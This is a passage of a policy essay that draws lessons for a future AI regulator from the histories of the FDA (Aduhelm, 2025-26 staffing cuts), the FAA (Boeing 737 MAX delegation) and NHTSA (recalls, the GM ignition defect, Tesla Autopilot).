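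The approval of Aduhelm damaged the FDA's standing with scientists more directly. Biogen had stopped both main trials of the Alzheimer's drug in 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. Later analysis suggested that one of them had shown a small benefit at a high dose. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug anyway on 7 June 2021. It granted accelerated approval because Aduhelm removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains.

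Three advisers resigned, including Kesselheim. Biogen priced the drug at $56,000 a year. Some leading hospitals declined to give it, and Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, covered it only for patients in clinical trials. In effect, other institutions reviewed the drug again because they didn't trust the FDA's decision. Congressional investigators later found that the agency had worked unusually closely with Biogen. The company abandoned the drug in 2024.

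The FDA had some reason for its decision. Patients and their families had pleaded for a treatment, and later drugs that remove amyloid have slowed the disease modestly in trials. But the advisers had objected to the evidence for this drug, and the agency then approved it on grounds it hadn't asked them to judge. Patients' groups were grateful, but many scientists concluded that the FDA listened to experts only when it liked their advice.

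### The FDA in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has tested how much of the FDA's reputation depends on its staff. The agency dismissed about 700 employees in February 2025, and Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cut another 3,500 that April. Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees the agency, cites the health department's own figures in a letter asking Congress's auditors to investigate. By April 2026 the FDA had 4,550 fewer staff, a fall of almost 22%. It had hired 350 of the 3,200 reviewers and investigators it had planned to hire. It had also spent company fees meant for reviews on severance and unused leave.

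The losses reached the people who review drugs. The FDA's drug center had a net loss of 1,093 employees in fiscal 2025, after gaining 259 the year before (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). In November 2026, the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). Filling them won't immediately restore the agency's old capacity because, according to the GAO, a new inspector can take two to three years to train.

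Leaders changed even faster than staff. The drug center had six directors in one year, according to Fortune (2026). One of them resigned after allegations that he had used his position against a former business partner. The commissioner, Marty Makary, resigned on 12 May 2026. The White House nominated Heidi Overton to replace him but withdrew her name in November after Republican senators wavered (Scripps News, *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support*, 2026). The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, then resigned, effective 4 December (Bascom and Cooper, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, 2026).

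Kennedy chose Sara Brenner, a physician who had been the agency's interim head before. He said career staff respected her. Bettelheim (2026), in *MAHA ally Sara Brenner becomes acting FDA chief*, calls her a vaccine skeptic and sees the choice as a sign of how much Kennedy's health movement will drive the agency's decisions. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reports that some analysts now expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term.

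Makary's main program, announced in June 2025, offered vouchers to drugs that fit "national priorities" and was meant to cut their review from ten to twelve months to one or two. Peter Stein, who once ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers" (RAPS's *DIA*). *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months early. The legal standard for approval stayed the same, but some companies received vouchers after discussing price cuts with the administration, and it wasn't entirely clear who chose the drugs or why. Because the pressure came from the government, this is political steering rather than capture in the strict sense, but it weakens the agency's procedural reputation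 in much the same way.

Officials also exaggerated the program's speed. Kennedy boasted that the FDA had approved a cancer drug in 45 days and that its previous best was 310 days. FactCheck.org found that the drug was already on the market and that the approval only extended it to more patients. The FDA took 104 days from submission to approval, and the 310 days were an average for new drug applications. In 1996 the agency had approved an HIV drug in 42 days.

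Reuters reported in November 2026 that the FDA had shelved the vouchers, which the health department denies. By then career scientists had taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still in the program, according to McGovern. In February 2026 the agency had announced a less publicized change that may matter more. It would normally require one trial of a drug's effectiveness instead of two, as RAPS notes. The FDA had long accepted single trials for cancer drugs. A second trial is expensive, but it is the best protection against a lucky result in the first.

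So far the staff cuts have had less effect on review speed than many people expected. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) reports that the drug center approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, 44 of them by their deadline. According to The FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*, an Endpoints News analysis of 53 novel products also found little slowing. Both counts include only approved drugs, so they leave out any application that was delayed and still undecided at the end of the year.

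Analysts at the investment bank RBC looked at a wider set of decisions and found more delays. In the third quarter of 2025 the FDA missed 11% of its deadlines, compared with an average of 4%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3*. In the second half of the year it completed 78% of approvals on time, down from the usual 85% to 90%. These delays are modest for an agency that had lost so many people.

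Nobody has yet measured whether the reviews got worse. Vioxx stayed on the market for more than five years before it was withdrawn, so mistakes from 2025 may not be obvious until about 2030. Review times don't measure how far public trust has fallen either; that takes surveys. The damage among experts is easier to see. A dozen former commissioners, who rarely agree to criticize a successor, publicly denounced a plan to change how the agency approves vaccines.

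### Did reputation protect patients or slow the agency down?

Carpenter's history of the FDA supports a favorable reading, in which officials protected patients because their own reputations depended on it. Thalidomide is the best evidence for this. Regulators in many countries considered the drug, and the FDA reviewer who asked for more data prevented thousands of injuries. The FDA's review of old drugs is less famous but covered far more products, and it required the agency to confront companies and doctors who wanted to be left alone.

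On an unfavorable reading, officials who fear another thalidomide will hold back good drugs, since the patients who die waiting rarely know whom to blame. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs reaching the American market had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, with little sign that the remaining drugs were better. Critics replied that the decline had started before the law and had also occurred in other countries. The user fees provide a cleaner test. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. The estimate depends on assumptions about how much each drug helped, but the gap is large.

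Each reading seems right about different decades. The FDA was probably too slow in the 1970s and 1980s, and its reputation for caution gave it little reason to change until activists made delay embarrassing. The charge of slowness is much weaker today. American reviews have been among the fastest in the world since the 1990s, and 32 of the 46 novel drugs of 2025 won approval in the United States before anywhere else. The agency's worst failures since then, Vioxx and Aduhelm, came from approving a drug and being slow to act on doubts about it. Concern for its reputation pushes an agency to avoid the mistakes its audiences can see, and the FDA's audiences have changed which mistakes are visible.

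### What an AI body could copy

An AI agency could adopt some of the FDA's methods without any new science. It could have engineers, security experts and biologists write separate reviews of a model. It could ask outside experts to vote in public and explain its decision whenever it overruled them. It could publish its rejection letters, as the FDA began to do in September 2025. It could also give the staff who investigate a released model a separate chain of command from the staff who cleared it, a separation the FDA lacked during the Vioxx affair. If AI companies pay for their oversight, Congress could set the fees so that the agency doesn't have to negotiate its targets with the firms it judges.

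The FDA's veto is harder to copy for AI. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA is strong because a company can't market a drug without its approval, whereas AI products reach the public in many ways and it is often unclear when one has entered the market. Courts would also defer less to a new agency, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The AI Now Institute therefore advises Congress to spell out a new agency's powers, which is sensible but difficult when the technology keeps changing.

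An AI agency also could not rely on an independent profession as the FDA relied on medicine. Doctors stood between drug companies and patients, and university pharmacologists trained the FDA's reviewers and cared what the agency thought of their work. The American Medical Association's laboratory found the poison in Elixir Sulfanilamide when the company's own laboratory had not tested for it. AI has academic and nonprofit researchers who test models, but the companies employ many of the leading experts and can hire most of the others. An AI agency's staff may most want the respect of people who work for the firms they oversee.

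The FDA also had decades to build its reputation. It gained power over new drugs 32 years after the 1906 law, and power to require evidence that they worked 24 years after that. Kelsey held the thalidomide file for 18 months. An AI company might release several models in that time, and an AI agency that took that long to review each one would lose the support of everyone except the industry's strongest critics.

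A new AI agency would most resemble the FDA of 1937, which had a weak law and few staff and built its reputation by responding well to a disaster it had no power to prevent. An AI agency without a veto could do something similar if it could investigate serious incidents, publish its findings and tell Congress which powers it had lacked. It would need investigators in place before an incident, and either the company's cooperation or a legal right to the company's records. It could do little after some disasters, such as the theft of a model, because nobody can recover a model once thieves have copied it.

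## How delegating safety checks to Boeing damaged the FAA's standing

The FDA's own employees review new drugs, but most of the people who check a new Boeing aircraft against federal safety rules work for Boeing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), part of the Department of Transportation, has delegated certification work like this for more than 50 years. Other countries largely accepted the FAA's judgment for most of that time, but they began to doubt it after two crashes of the same new Boeing model.

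### How an aircraft gets approved

A new aircraft design needs a type certificate, which confirms that it meets the FAA's standards. Each aircraft built then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA has to find that the manufacturer has shown compliance, but federal law lets the agency delegate many of these findings to qualified private individuals, known as designees.

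The FAA used to appoint each designee itself. Many worked for manufacturers, but each had a contact at the agency who oversaw their work. In October 2005 the FAA issued a rule, fully in force four years later, that let it authorize experienced companies to choose and manage their own designees. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing paid and supervised all of its roughly 1,500 designees. Boeing managers passed information between the designees and the FAA, partly so that the agency's engineers would get fewer questions. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that designees once knew they would lose their livelihoods if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer existed.

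The FAA was supposed to delegate familiar, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for Boeing's 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### Why delegate at all?

Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any official could, and the FAA can't afford to hire thousands of people like them. After the crashes, the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), notes that most of the world's aviation authorities also delegate. The panel thought even extensive delegation was safe if the agency stayed closely involved.

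US airlines' safety record is little evidence of how well the new system judged new designs. From 2010 to 2018, they had one passenger death in more than 90 million flights, which seemed to support delegation. But most of those flights used designs that were older than the 2005 rule, and better engines, training and air traffic control all contributed to the record.

The obvious objection to delegation is that designees have to find fault with their own employer's product. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the designees who responded had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, one for every 33 designees. Only 24 were engineers, and only six of those were senior. In February 2017, a month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing its engineers and inspectors warned that trusting a company under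 financial pressure to always make the right findings "contradicts human nature".

### The duty to promote aviation

Until 1996 the FAA also had competing mandates, because a 1958 law required it to promote aviation as well as regulate it. In May 1996 a fire in the cargo hold caused a ValuJet airliner to crash in Florida, killing 110 people. Transportation Secretary Federico Peña at first assured the public that ValuJet was safe, but the FAA grounded the airline the following month. Investigators later partly blamed the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that kind of hold.

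That October, Congress removed promotion from the FAA's main duties and made safety its highest priority. The lawmakers who negotiated the final text wanted to address a public perception that the FAA's duties conflicted. They wrote that they didn't mean to change the agency's organization or functions. The law still requires the FAA's administrator to encourage the development of civil aeronautics.

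It is hard to find a change in the FAA's conduct after the law changed. In 2003 the agency started a program that treated airlines as its customers, and in 2005 it issued the delegation rule. In 2008 FAA whistleblowers told Congress that a supervisor had let Southwest Airlines keep flying dozens of jets that were overdue for inspection.

A former FAA engineer told the House committee that during the certification of Boeing's 787, a colleague had proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in steel in case they caught fire. FAA managers didn't support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's designees, who concluded that the batteries needed no enclosure. After batteries on two aircraft burned or smoked in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required a steel enclosure.

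In a survey that ended in February 2020, many of the FAA's safety staff said their leaders were "overly concerned with achieving the business-oriented outcomes of industry stakeholders". One employee compared meetings with Boeing to "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". Only a quarter of the staff responded, and unhappy people may have been more likely to reply. Flying also became much safer after 1996, so the new law may have helped, though nobody can isolate its effect. But the FAA, like the nuclear regulator, kept its staff and methods after the law changed, and it still depended on manufacturers.

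### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new, fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX updated a design that the FAA had first approved in 1967, and Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly it without simulator training. Its engines were larger and in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To correct this, Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for measuring the angle of the oncoming air.

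In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. The House Transportation Committee identified four designees who knew about the test and found no evidence that any of them told the FAA, though no rule required them to.

In June 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might lead to "greater certification and training impact". A designee agreed to the plan. Boeing later told the committee that employees at the meeting had decided to keep the name MCAS, but according to the record, they planned to use the name internally.

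In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that made MCAS more powerful at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the office that oversaw Boeing didn't know about it either. FAA test pilots in a third office knew about it because it affected their flights, but they didn't tell the others. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with its request about the manual.

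Designees raised some of the right concerns inside Boeing. One asked in 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS, and in 2016 one questioned whether pilots could cope if it activated repeatedly. Their colleagues explained the concerns away, and the agency never heard about them. The agency had also given up its best chance to find the problem itself. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA had at first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing.

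### Two crashes and the order of the groundings

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The day before, another crew had the same problem on the same aircraft and regained control by cutting power to the part of the tail that MCAS moved, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log.

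Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for such a failure, but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if the problem wasn't fixed. In February 2019, the FAA office that oversaw Boeing drafted a review of MCAS and found no violation of the rules. On 10 March, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after another faulty sensor triggered MCAS, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

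| Date in 2019 | Other regulators | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | China grounds the MAX | Tells other countries that the MAX can keep flying |
| 12 March | Australia, Singapore, Britain and the EU ground it | Sees "no basis" for grounding it |
| 13 March | New Zealand, Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Canada ground it | Grounds it at 3 p.m. |

Countries had long followed the FAA on such questions. Fortune (2019) noted that Britain and Australia, both close American allies, broke with that convention by acting before the FAA, and that other countries' decisions helped to legitimize China's. DW's *Boeing grounds entire 737 MAX fleet* (2019) reported that Canada's transport minister said the two flights had a "similar profile".

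The FAA said it was waiting for data. On the morning of 13 March, Boeing showed the FAA's head of safety, Ali Bahrami, how closely the two flight paths matched. The company also told him that a part from the wreckage showed the wing flaps were up, which is when MCAS can activate. He immediately recommended grounding the fleet.

The FAA was protecting its technical reputation by refusing to act without evidence. The first regulators to ground the MAX probably had no better evidence, but they thought two crashes of nearly new aircraft of the same model within five months were reason enough to protect passengers. Waiting damaged the FAA's moral reputation, and its technical one too when the other regulators turned out to be right. The FAA also looked dependent on Boeing, which had supplied much of the evidence that changed its mind.

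### Was it capture?

The House committee's report, written by its Democratic staff, blamed "regulatory capture". Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But two less political reviews support many of its factual claims. The international panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's work on it. In February 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG, the department's internal watchdog, found that Boeing's system didn't ensure that designees were independent enough. It also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, which still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

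Some of the evidence fits capture in the strict sense. The committee found several cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favor. In 2012 a separate committee on certification recommended that the FAA expand delegation. One of its two chairs was Bahrami, then an FAA manager, and the other worked on Boeing's designee program. Bahrami later spent several years at the aerospace industry's main trade association, then returned to the FAA to lead safety.

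Capture doesn't explain the other failures. Boeing didn't tell the FAA about its simulator test, and one FAA office didn't tell another about the redesign. Congress also shares responsibility, since the 2012 committee was created because lawmakers had told the FAA to work with industry on certification. With 24 engineers in its Boeing office, even a completely loyal agency might have missed the problem.

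### Foreign regulators check for themselves

AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the panel's findings a blow to the FAA's primacy among the world's regulators. Other regulators' later decisions are the clearest evidence of that blow. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) insisted on doing its own review of the redesigned MAX, and its pilots flew the aircraft in September 2020. The FAA lifted its grounding that November. Brazil followed within about a week, but Canada and the EU waited until January 2021. Canada also added its own procedure for silencing a false warning that could distract pilots. Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023, though tension with the United States may explain part of that delay.

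EASA also said that it would examine later American designs more closely, including Boeing's 777X. These reviews are better evidence of lost trust than critical headlines, because they take scarce engineers away from other work. They also make FAA approval less valuable to Boeing, which could once rely on it abroad. A manufacturer that gets a lenient review at home may therefore face closer review abroad later, although that prospect didn't deter Boeing.

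### Repairing the system

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It gave the FAA the final say over whom a company appoints as a designee, required that designees be able to speak to the agency directly, and set fines for interfering with their work. Manufacturers must now disclose critical safety information, including details of any system that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilot. Before delegating work on a new or critical feature, the FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will respond to it.

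These provisions address quite precisely what went wrong with MCAS, but putting them into practice has taken longer. The department's watchdog made 14 recommendations in 2021, and its website still lists two as open. One concerns the rule on new technology in old designs, and the other the officials who review pilot training. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported that Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with designees, but that managers could still retaliate against them.

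On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in midair. Nobody died. Investigators found that bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing. The FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day, and EASA adopted the order, so the FAA had not lost all its authority abroad. The FAA also limited Boeing's production of the MAX to 38 a month. Its administrator at the time, Mike Whitaker, told Congress that the agency's oversight had been "too hands-off", with too many audits of paperwork and too few inspections.

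The FAA had already taken back some of Boeing's authority, issuing every airworthiness certificate itself for the MAX from 2019 and for the 787 from 2022. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, describes how the FAA tested whether Boeing was ready to resume this work. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the final checks in alternating weeks. In July 2026, the agency said the two had been reaching similar findings and gave Boeing back the authority for both models. It had also raised the production limit to 47 a month.

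Comparing the two sets of findings was a sensible but limited test. Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing them, and the final checks determine whether a finished aircraft matches its approved design. Every MAX with the original MCAS could have passed those checks, because the fault was in the design. The test therefore gives little reason to trust designees with another unfamiliar system.

### Private auditors for AI

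Like Boeing's designees, the independent verification organizations in some of the AI bills would depend on the company they examined for their income. They would also know less about the product than the people who built it, and a small government office would have to supervise them.

One lesson of the MAX is that a verifier should have to report alarming test results even if the developer has broken no rule. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would make verifiers report an imminent catastrophic risk, but the risk found in Boeing's 2012 simulator test probably wouldn't have counted as imminent, because the aircraft was years from carrying passengers. Verifiers also need to be able to talk to the government without going through the developer's managers. The government could retest some of the models that verifiers had passed, much as the FAA took turns with Boeing, but without telling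 anyone beforehand which ones.

Unlike the Boeing employees who did safety checks for the FAA, AI verifiers would work for separate firms, so a developer's managers couldn't demote them. But the developer could switch to another firm, and with so few frontier developers, losing one client might ruin a verification firm. Congress could reduce this pressure by having the government assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on all developers.

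Boeing's designees also had decades of detailed rules to apply, and the MAX still complied with them closely enough to win approval. Verifiers under the revised FRONTIER Act would often have to decide for themselves what is safe enough. The principle that a regulator should review new and critical features itself is also hard to apply to frontier AI. Almost everything important about a frontier model is new, so a regulator following that principle would have little left to delegate.

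The FAA at least had engineers who had certified aircraft before. An AI office that delegated all testing from the start might never learn enough to notice a bad verifier. A new office would therefore need to test some models itself from the beginning, even if verifiers could do the work faster.

Finally, the FAA's mistakes were relatively easy for others to see and correct. Both crashes were public, and foreign regulators could ban the MAX from their airspace within days. Only 387 of the aircraft were in service, and airlines knew where each one was. A dangerous AI model may do harm that nobody traces back to it, and it may have copies in places nobody knows about.

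## Why NHTSA turned from writing rules to recalling cars

An American carmaker can decide for itself that a new model meets federal safety standards and start selling it, without the government approval that a new drug or aircraft needs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which belongs to the same department as the FAA, writes the standards, tests some cars for compliance, publishes crash-test ratings for buyers, and investigates defects. If a car turns out to be dangerous, NHTSA can make the manufacturer recall it and fix it for free.

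Until 2026, American AI developers released their models much as automakers release cars, except that they had no federal standards to certify against. NHTSA's history is therefore a useful guide to what a regulator does when it can act only after a product is on sale.

### Losing over rules and winning over recalls

In 1966, Congress unanimously passed the law that created the agency. Congress wanted the agency to make carmakers develop safety technology they wouldn't have developed on their own, and treated cost as a secondary concern. It added the recall power almost as an afterthought, since broken parts cause few crashes. But by the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped issuing major new rules and was concentrating on recalls. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst, in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, argue that American courts and politicians made it hard for the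 agency to defend rules but easy to defend recalls.

Companies could challenge a rule in court before anyone had tried to comply with it. From 1968 to 1978, the first decade of litigation, NHTSA lost six of ten such cases. The best known is *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), about a rule on passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic seat belts, which protect occupants without their having to do anything. The court rejected several of Chrysler's objections but sent the rule back because NHTSA hadn't described its crash-test dummies precisely enough. In 1978 the agency also lost a case over antilock brakes. Judges wanted evidence that new technology worked on real roads, but carmakers had little reason to install it until a rule required it.

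The Chrysler ruling left carmakers one other way to comply, the ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until people buckled their seat belts. It appeared in 1974 models, and drivers hated it. Supporters estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but Congress banned them in October 1974, along with any seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. NHTSA hadn't wanted the interlock. Ford's Lee Iacocca had championed it, and the agency made it an option after Ford officials met President Nixon.

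The same 1974 law strengthened recalls, and the courts soon did too. In cases about General Motors wheels in 1975 and steering parts in 1977, judges accepted that NHTSA needed to show only a modest number of failures in a part that mattered for safety. It didn't have to explain the failures or show that anyone had been hurt.

| | Safety rules | Recalls |
|---|---|---|
| What NHTSA had to show | A practical requirement, an objective test and a safety need | More than a trivial number of failures in a safety part |
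| Courts in the 1970s | NHTSA lost six of ten cases | NHTSA won the leading cases |
| Congress in 1974 | Banned the interlock and gave itself a veto over some rules | Required free repairs, doubled fines and added subpoena power |
| White House cost-benefit review | Increasingly strict from the mid-1970s | None |

Passive restraints had another setback under President Reagan. In October 1981 NHTSA, by then led by Raymond Peck, a former coal lobbyist, canceled a later version of the rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* that the cancellation was arbitrary. The department issued a new version in 1984, and Congress finally required airbags in 1991.

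Peck found quieter ways to stop other rules. A proposed rule on rear-seat hooks would have cost a dollar per car. An engineer at the agency told the political scientist Marissa Golden that Peck kept sending it back and asking for a hook that cost 97 cents. Nearly a third of the professional staff left during these years, and Golden found that those who stayed cared more about avoiding another embarrassment than about winning a bigger budget.

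NHTSA began writing more rules around 2000, mostly because Congress told it to, but the rules rarely required much of carmakers. In 2007, for example, it set a standard for electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, but about 98% of the systems already on the road met that standard.

### Did the courts really do it?

In *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* (2013), the law professor told a Senate subcommittee that the timing doesn't fit the view that court losses drove NHTSA from rules to recalls. NHTSA lost three cases in 1972, yet it issued an average of 56 final rules a year from 1973 to 1976, slightly more than in the four years before the losses. Proposed rules fell sharply only after Congress banned the interlock. Coglianese adds that any new agency writes many of its rules early, and that NHTSA's budget for operations and research shrank after 1972. He also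 found that defect recalls started by the agency, rather than by manufacturers, fell just after the court losses.

The two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same NHTSA study, which estimated that safety standards added an average of $268 to the cost of a car from 1968 to 1978 and $760 from 1991 to 2001, in constant dollars. Coglianese takes this as evidence that the agency kept regulating. Mashaw and Harfst point out that about 98% of the cost in 2001 came from standards already in force for 1974 models or from later upgrades to two of those standards.

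Coglianese seems right about the timing, and Mashaw and Harfst about the loss of ambition. The interlock, which appears in both accounts, probably did more damage than any court ruling. NHTSA needed only about nine months to fix its description of the dummies, but winning back drivers whose cars hadn't started was harder.

The turn to recalls probably led to more deaths. NHTSA credited its rules with saving about 23,000 lives in 2002, and 97.5% of these came from seven standards dating from the early 1970s or before. Recalls fix defects, but in a 2008 survey vehicle failures accounted for only 2.4% of crashes. Recalls may cost $4 billion a year, and McDonald (2009), in *Do Auto Recalls Benefit the Public?*, found that nobody, including NHTSA, knew whether their benefits justified the expense. One statistical study found that a recall cut a model's accidents by about 10%, though critics say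 the study overlooked other causes.

Reputation theory helps explain why Congress kept asking for more recalls anyway. A recall has an obvious culprit and visible victims. The people a safety rule saves usually never find out, while everyone it annoys knows whom to blame. An AI agency would similarly get more credit for making a developer fix a model after a scandal than for a requirement that prevented one.

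Recalls also can't fix a weakness that all manufacturers share. In 1988 a federal appeals court refused to order a recall of General Motors cars whose rear wheels allegedly locked too early during braking, because NHTSA had little evidence beyond complaints and comparable cars were no better. To get better brakes on every car, NHTSA had to write a rule. An AI regulator that could act only against defective models would have the same trouble with jailbreaks, since most models are vulnerable to these prompts that get them to ignore their safeguards.

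### The defect that NHTSA missed

A regulator that relies on recalls has to notice defects, and NHTSA missed one for a decade. In some General Motors cars, a bump from the driver's knee could turn the ignition key out of position, shutting off the engine and disabling the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM started recalling the cars in February 2014 and eventually recalled 8.7 million. By June 2015 its compensation fund had approved claims for 114 deaths.

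The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) lists early evidence of the ignition switch defect that NHTSA missed. In 2003 a driver reported that the car had shut off three times after a knee hit the keys, twice at 65 miles per hour. A contractor filed the complaint partly under headlight switches. In 2007 NHTSA received a report on a fatal crash from a Wisconsin state trooper, who wrote that the ignition switch had probably kept the airbags from deploying. Two NHTSA employees reviewed the report, but neither recorded the link between the switch and the airbags.

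That November a NHTSA panel considered investigating the airbags and decided against it without writing down why. Staff later said the panel had misunderstood when the airbags were supposed to open. The employee assigned to monitor the problem left in 2008, and nobody took over. From 2012 GM sent most of its reports in a file format that NHTSA's software couldn't read, and staff didn't notice until after the recall.

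The auditors found that these mistakes were part of a wider pattern. NHTSA received nearly 78,000 complaints in 2014, or about 330 per working day. One employee screened them first, typically in seconds each, and he spent about half of each day on other work. He set aside roughly 90% of them. Eight colleagues examined the rest, and three who handled airbag cases had no training in airbags.

NHTSA had the power to inspect companies' records to check what they reported, but had never done so. The head of the defects office said it relied on the "honor system". One manufacturer left out about 1,700 claims of death or injury. Others avoided the word "fire" and described a "strange odor" instead.

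The office's officials also worried about their reputation with carmakers. One manager said that repeatedly opening investigations that didn't end in recalls could damage the office's credibility with manufacturers. About 70% of its investigations in 2011 and 2012 led to recalls, but an office can raise that rate by avoiding hard cases. In 2013 employees proposed 56 investigations of cars and light trucks. Managers didn't pursue 32 of them and recorded no reason for 18 of those.

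The auditors had hindsight, and GM had not been honest with the agency. In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million to resolve a criminal case over hiding the defect. But the trooper had worked out the likely cause from a wreck and a search of NHTSA's own website, so the agency could have done the same. NHTSA was also slow to fix the office. In February 2016 the DOT Office of Inspector General (2016) reported that NHTSA still hadn't carried out a training plan it had written in response to a 2011 audit.

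An agency that receives incident reports from AI developers will need enough trained people to read them, and it should occasionally check a developer's records to see what the developer left out.

### Cars that drive themselves

NHTSA has come closest to overseeing AI in its work on driving software. Tesla's Autopilot is what engineers call a Level 2 system, meaning it can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Waymo's driverless taxis use what NHTSA calls an automated driving system. No federal standard yet specifies how well either kind must drive.

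In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes in which one of these systems had been active within the previous 30 seconds. NHTSA's *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) explains that the agency could do this under its existing power to demand information, so it didn't need a new law. That August it began investigating 11 crashes in which Teslas had driven into emergency scenes, and it eventually reviewed 956 crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, though it disputed the agency's analysis. The recall was a software update, mostly sent over the air, that gave inattentive drivers more warnings.

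Remote software updates solve an old problem with recalls, since owners bring in only about three-quarters of recalled cars for repair. But an update can reach every car without fixing the fault. NHTSA's first investigation of Tesla's Autopilot found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in ways that Tesla could have foreseen. In April 2024 the agency opened a second investigation to find out whether Tesla's update had worked, because some of the updated cars had crashed too. An AI developer can also update a model on its own servers overnight, but a regulator would still need to test the new version before calling the problem solved.

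The crash reports have helped NHTSA find cases to investigate, but they are poor evidence of how safe each system is. They don't show how many miles each system drove without crashing. NHTSA says that companies have also reported driver-assistance systems as fully automated ones, and the reverse. The public sees even less. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how redactions limit what people can learn from the federal records. (FSD is Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, which still needs a driver's supervision.)

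The Trump administration kept the reporting order in 2025 but relaxed it. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes and no longer have to report some minor ones. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* notes that some people had expected the administration to repeal the order. The department also made automated vehicles built in the United States eligible for a program of exemptions from safety standards, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

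NHTSA has continued to investigate Tesla. In October 2025 it announced an investigation of 2.88 million cars with Full Self-Driving, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). The agency was examining 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

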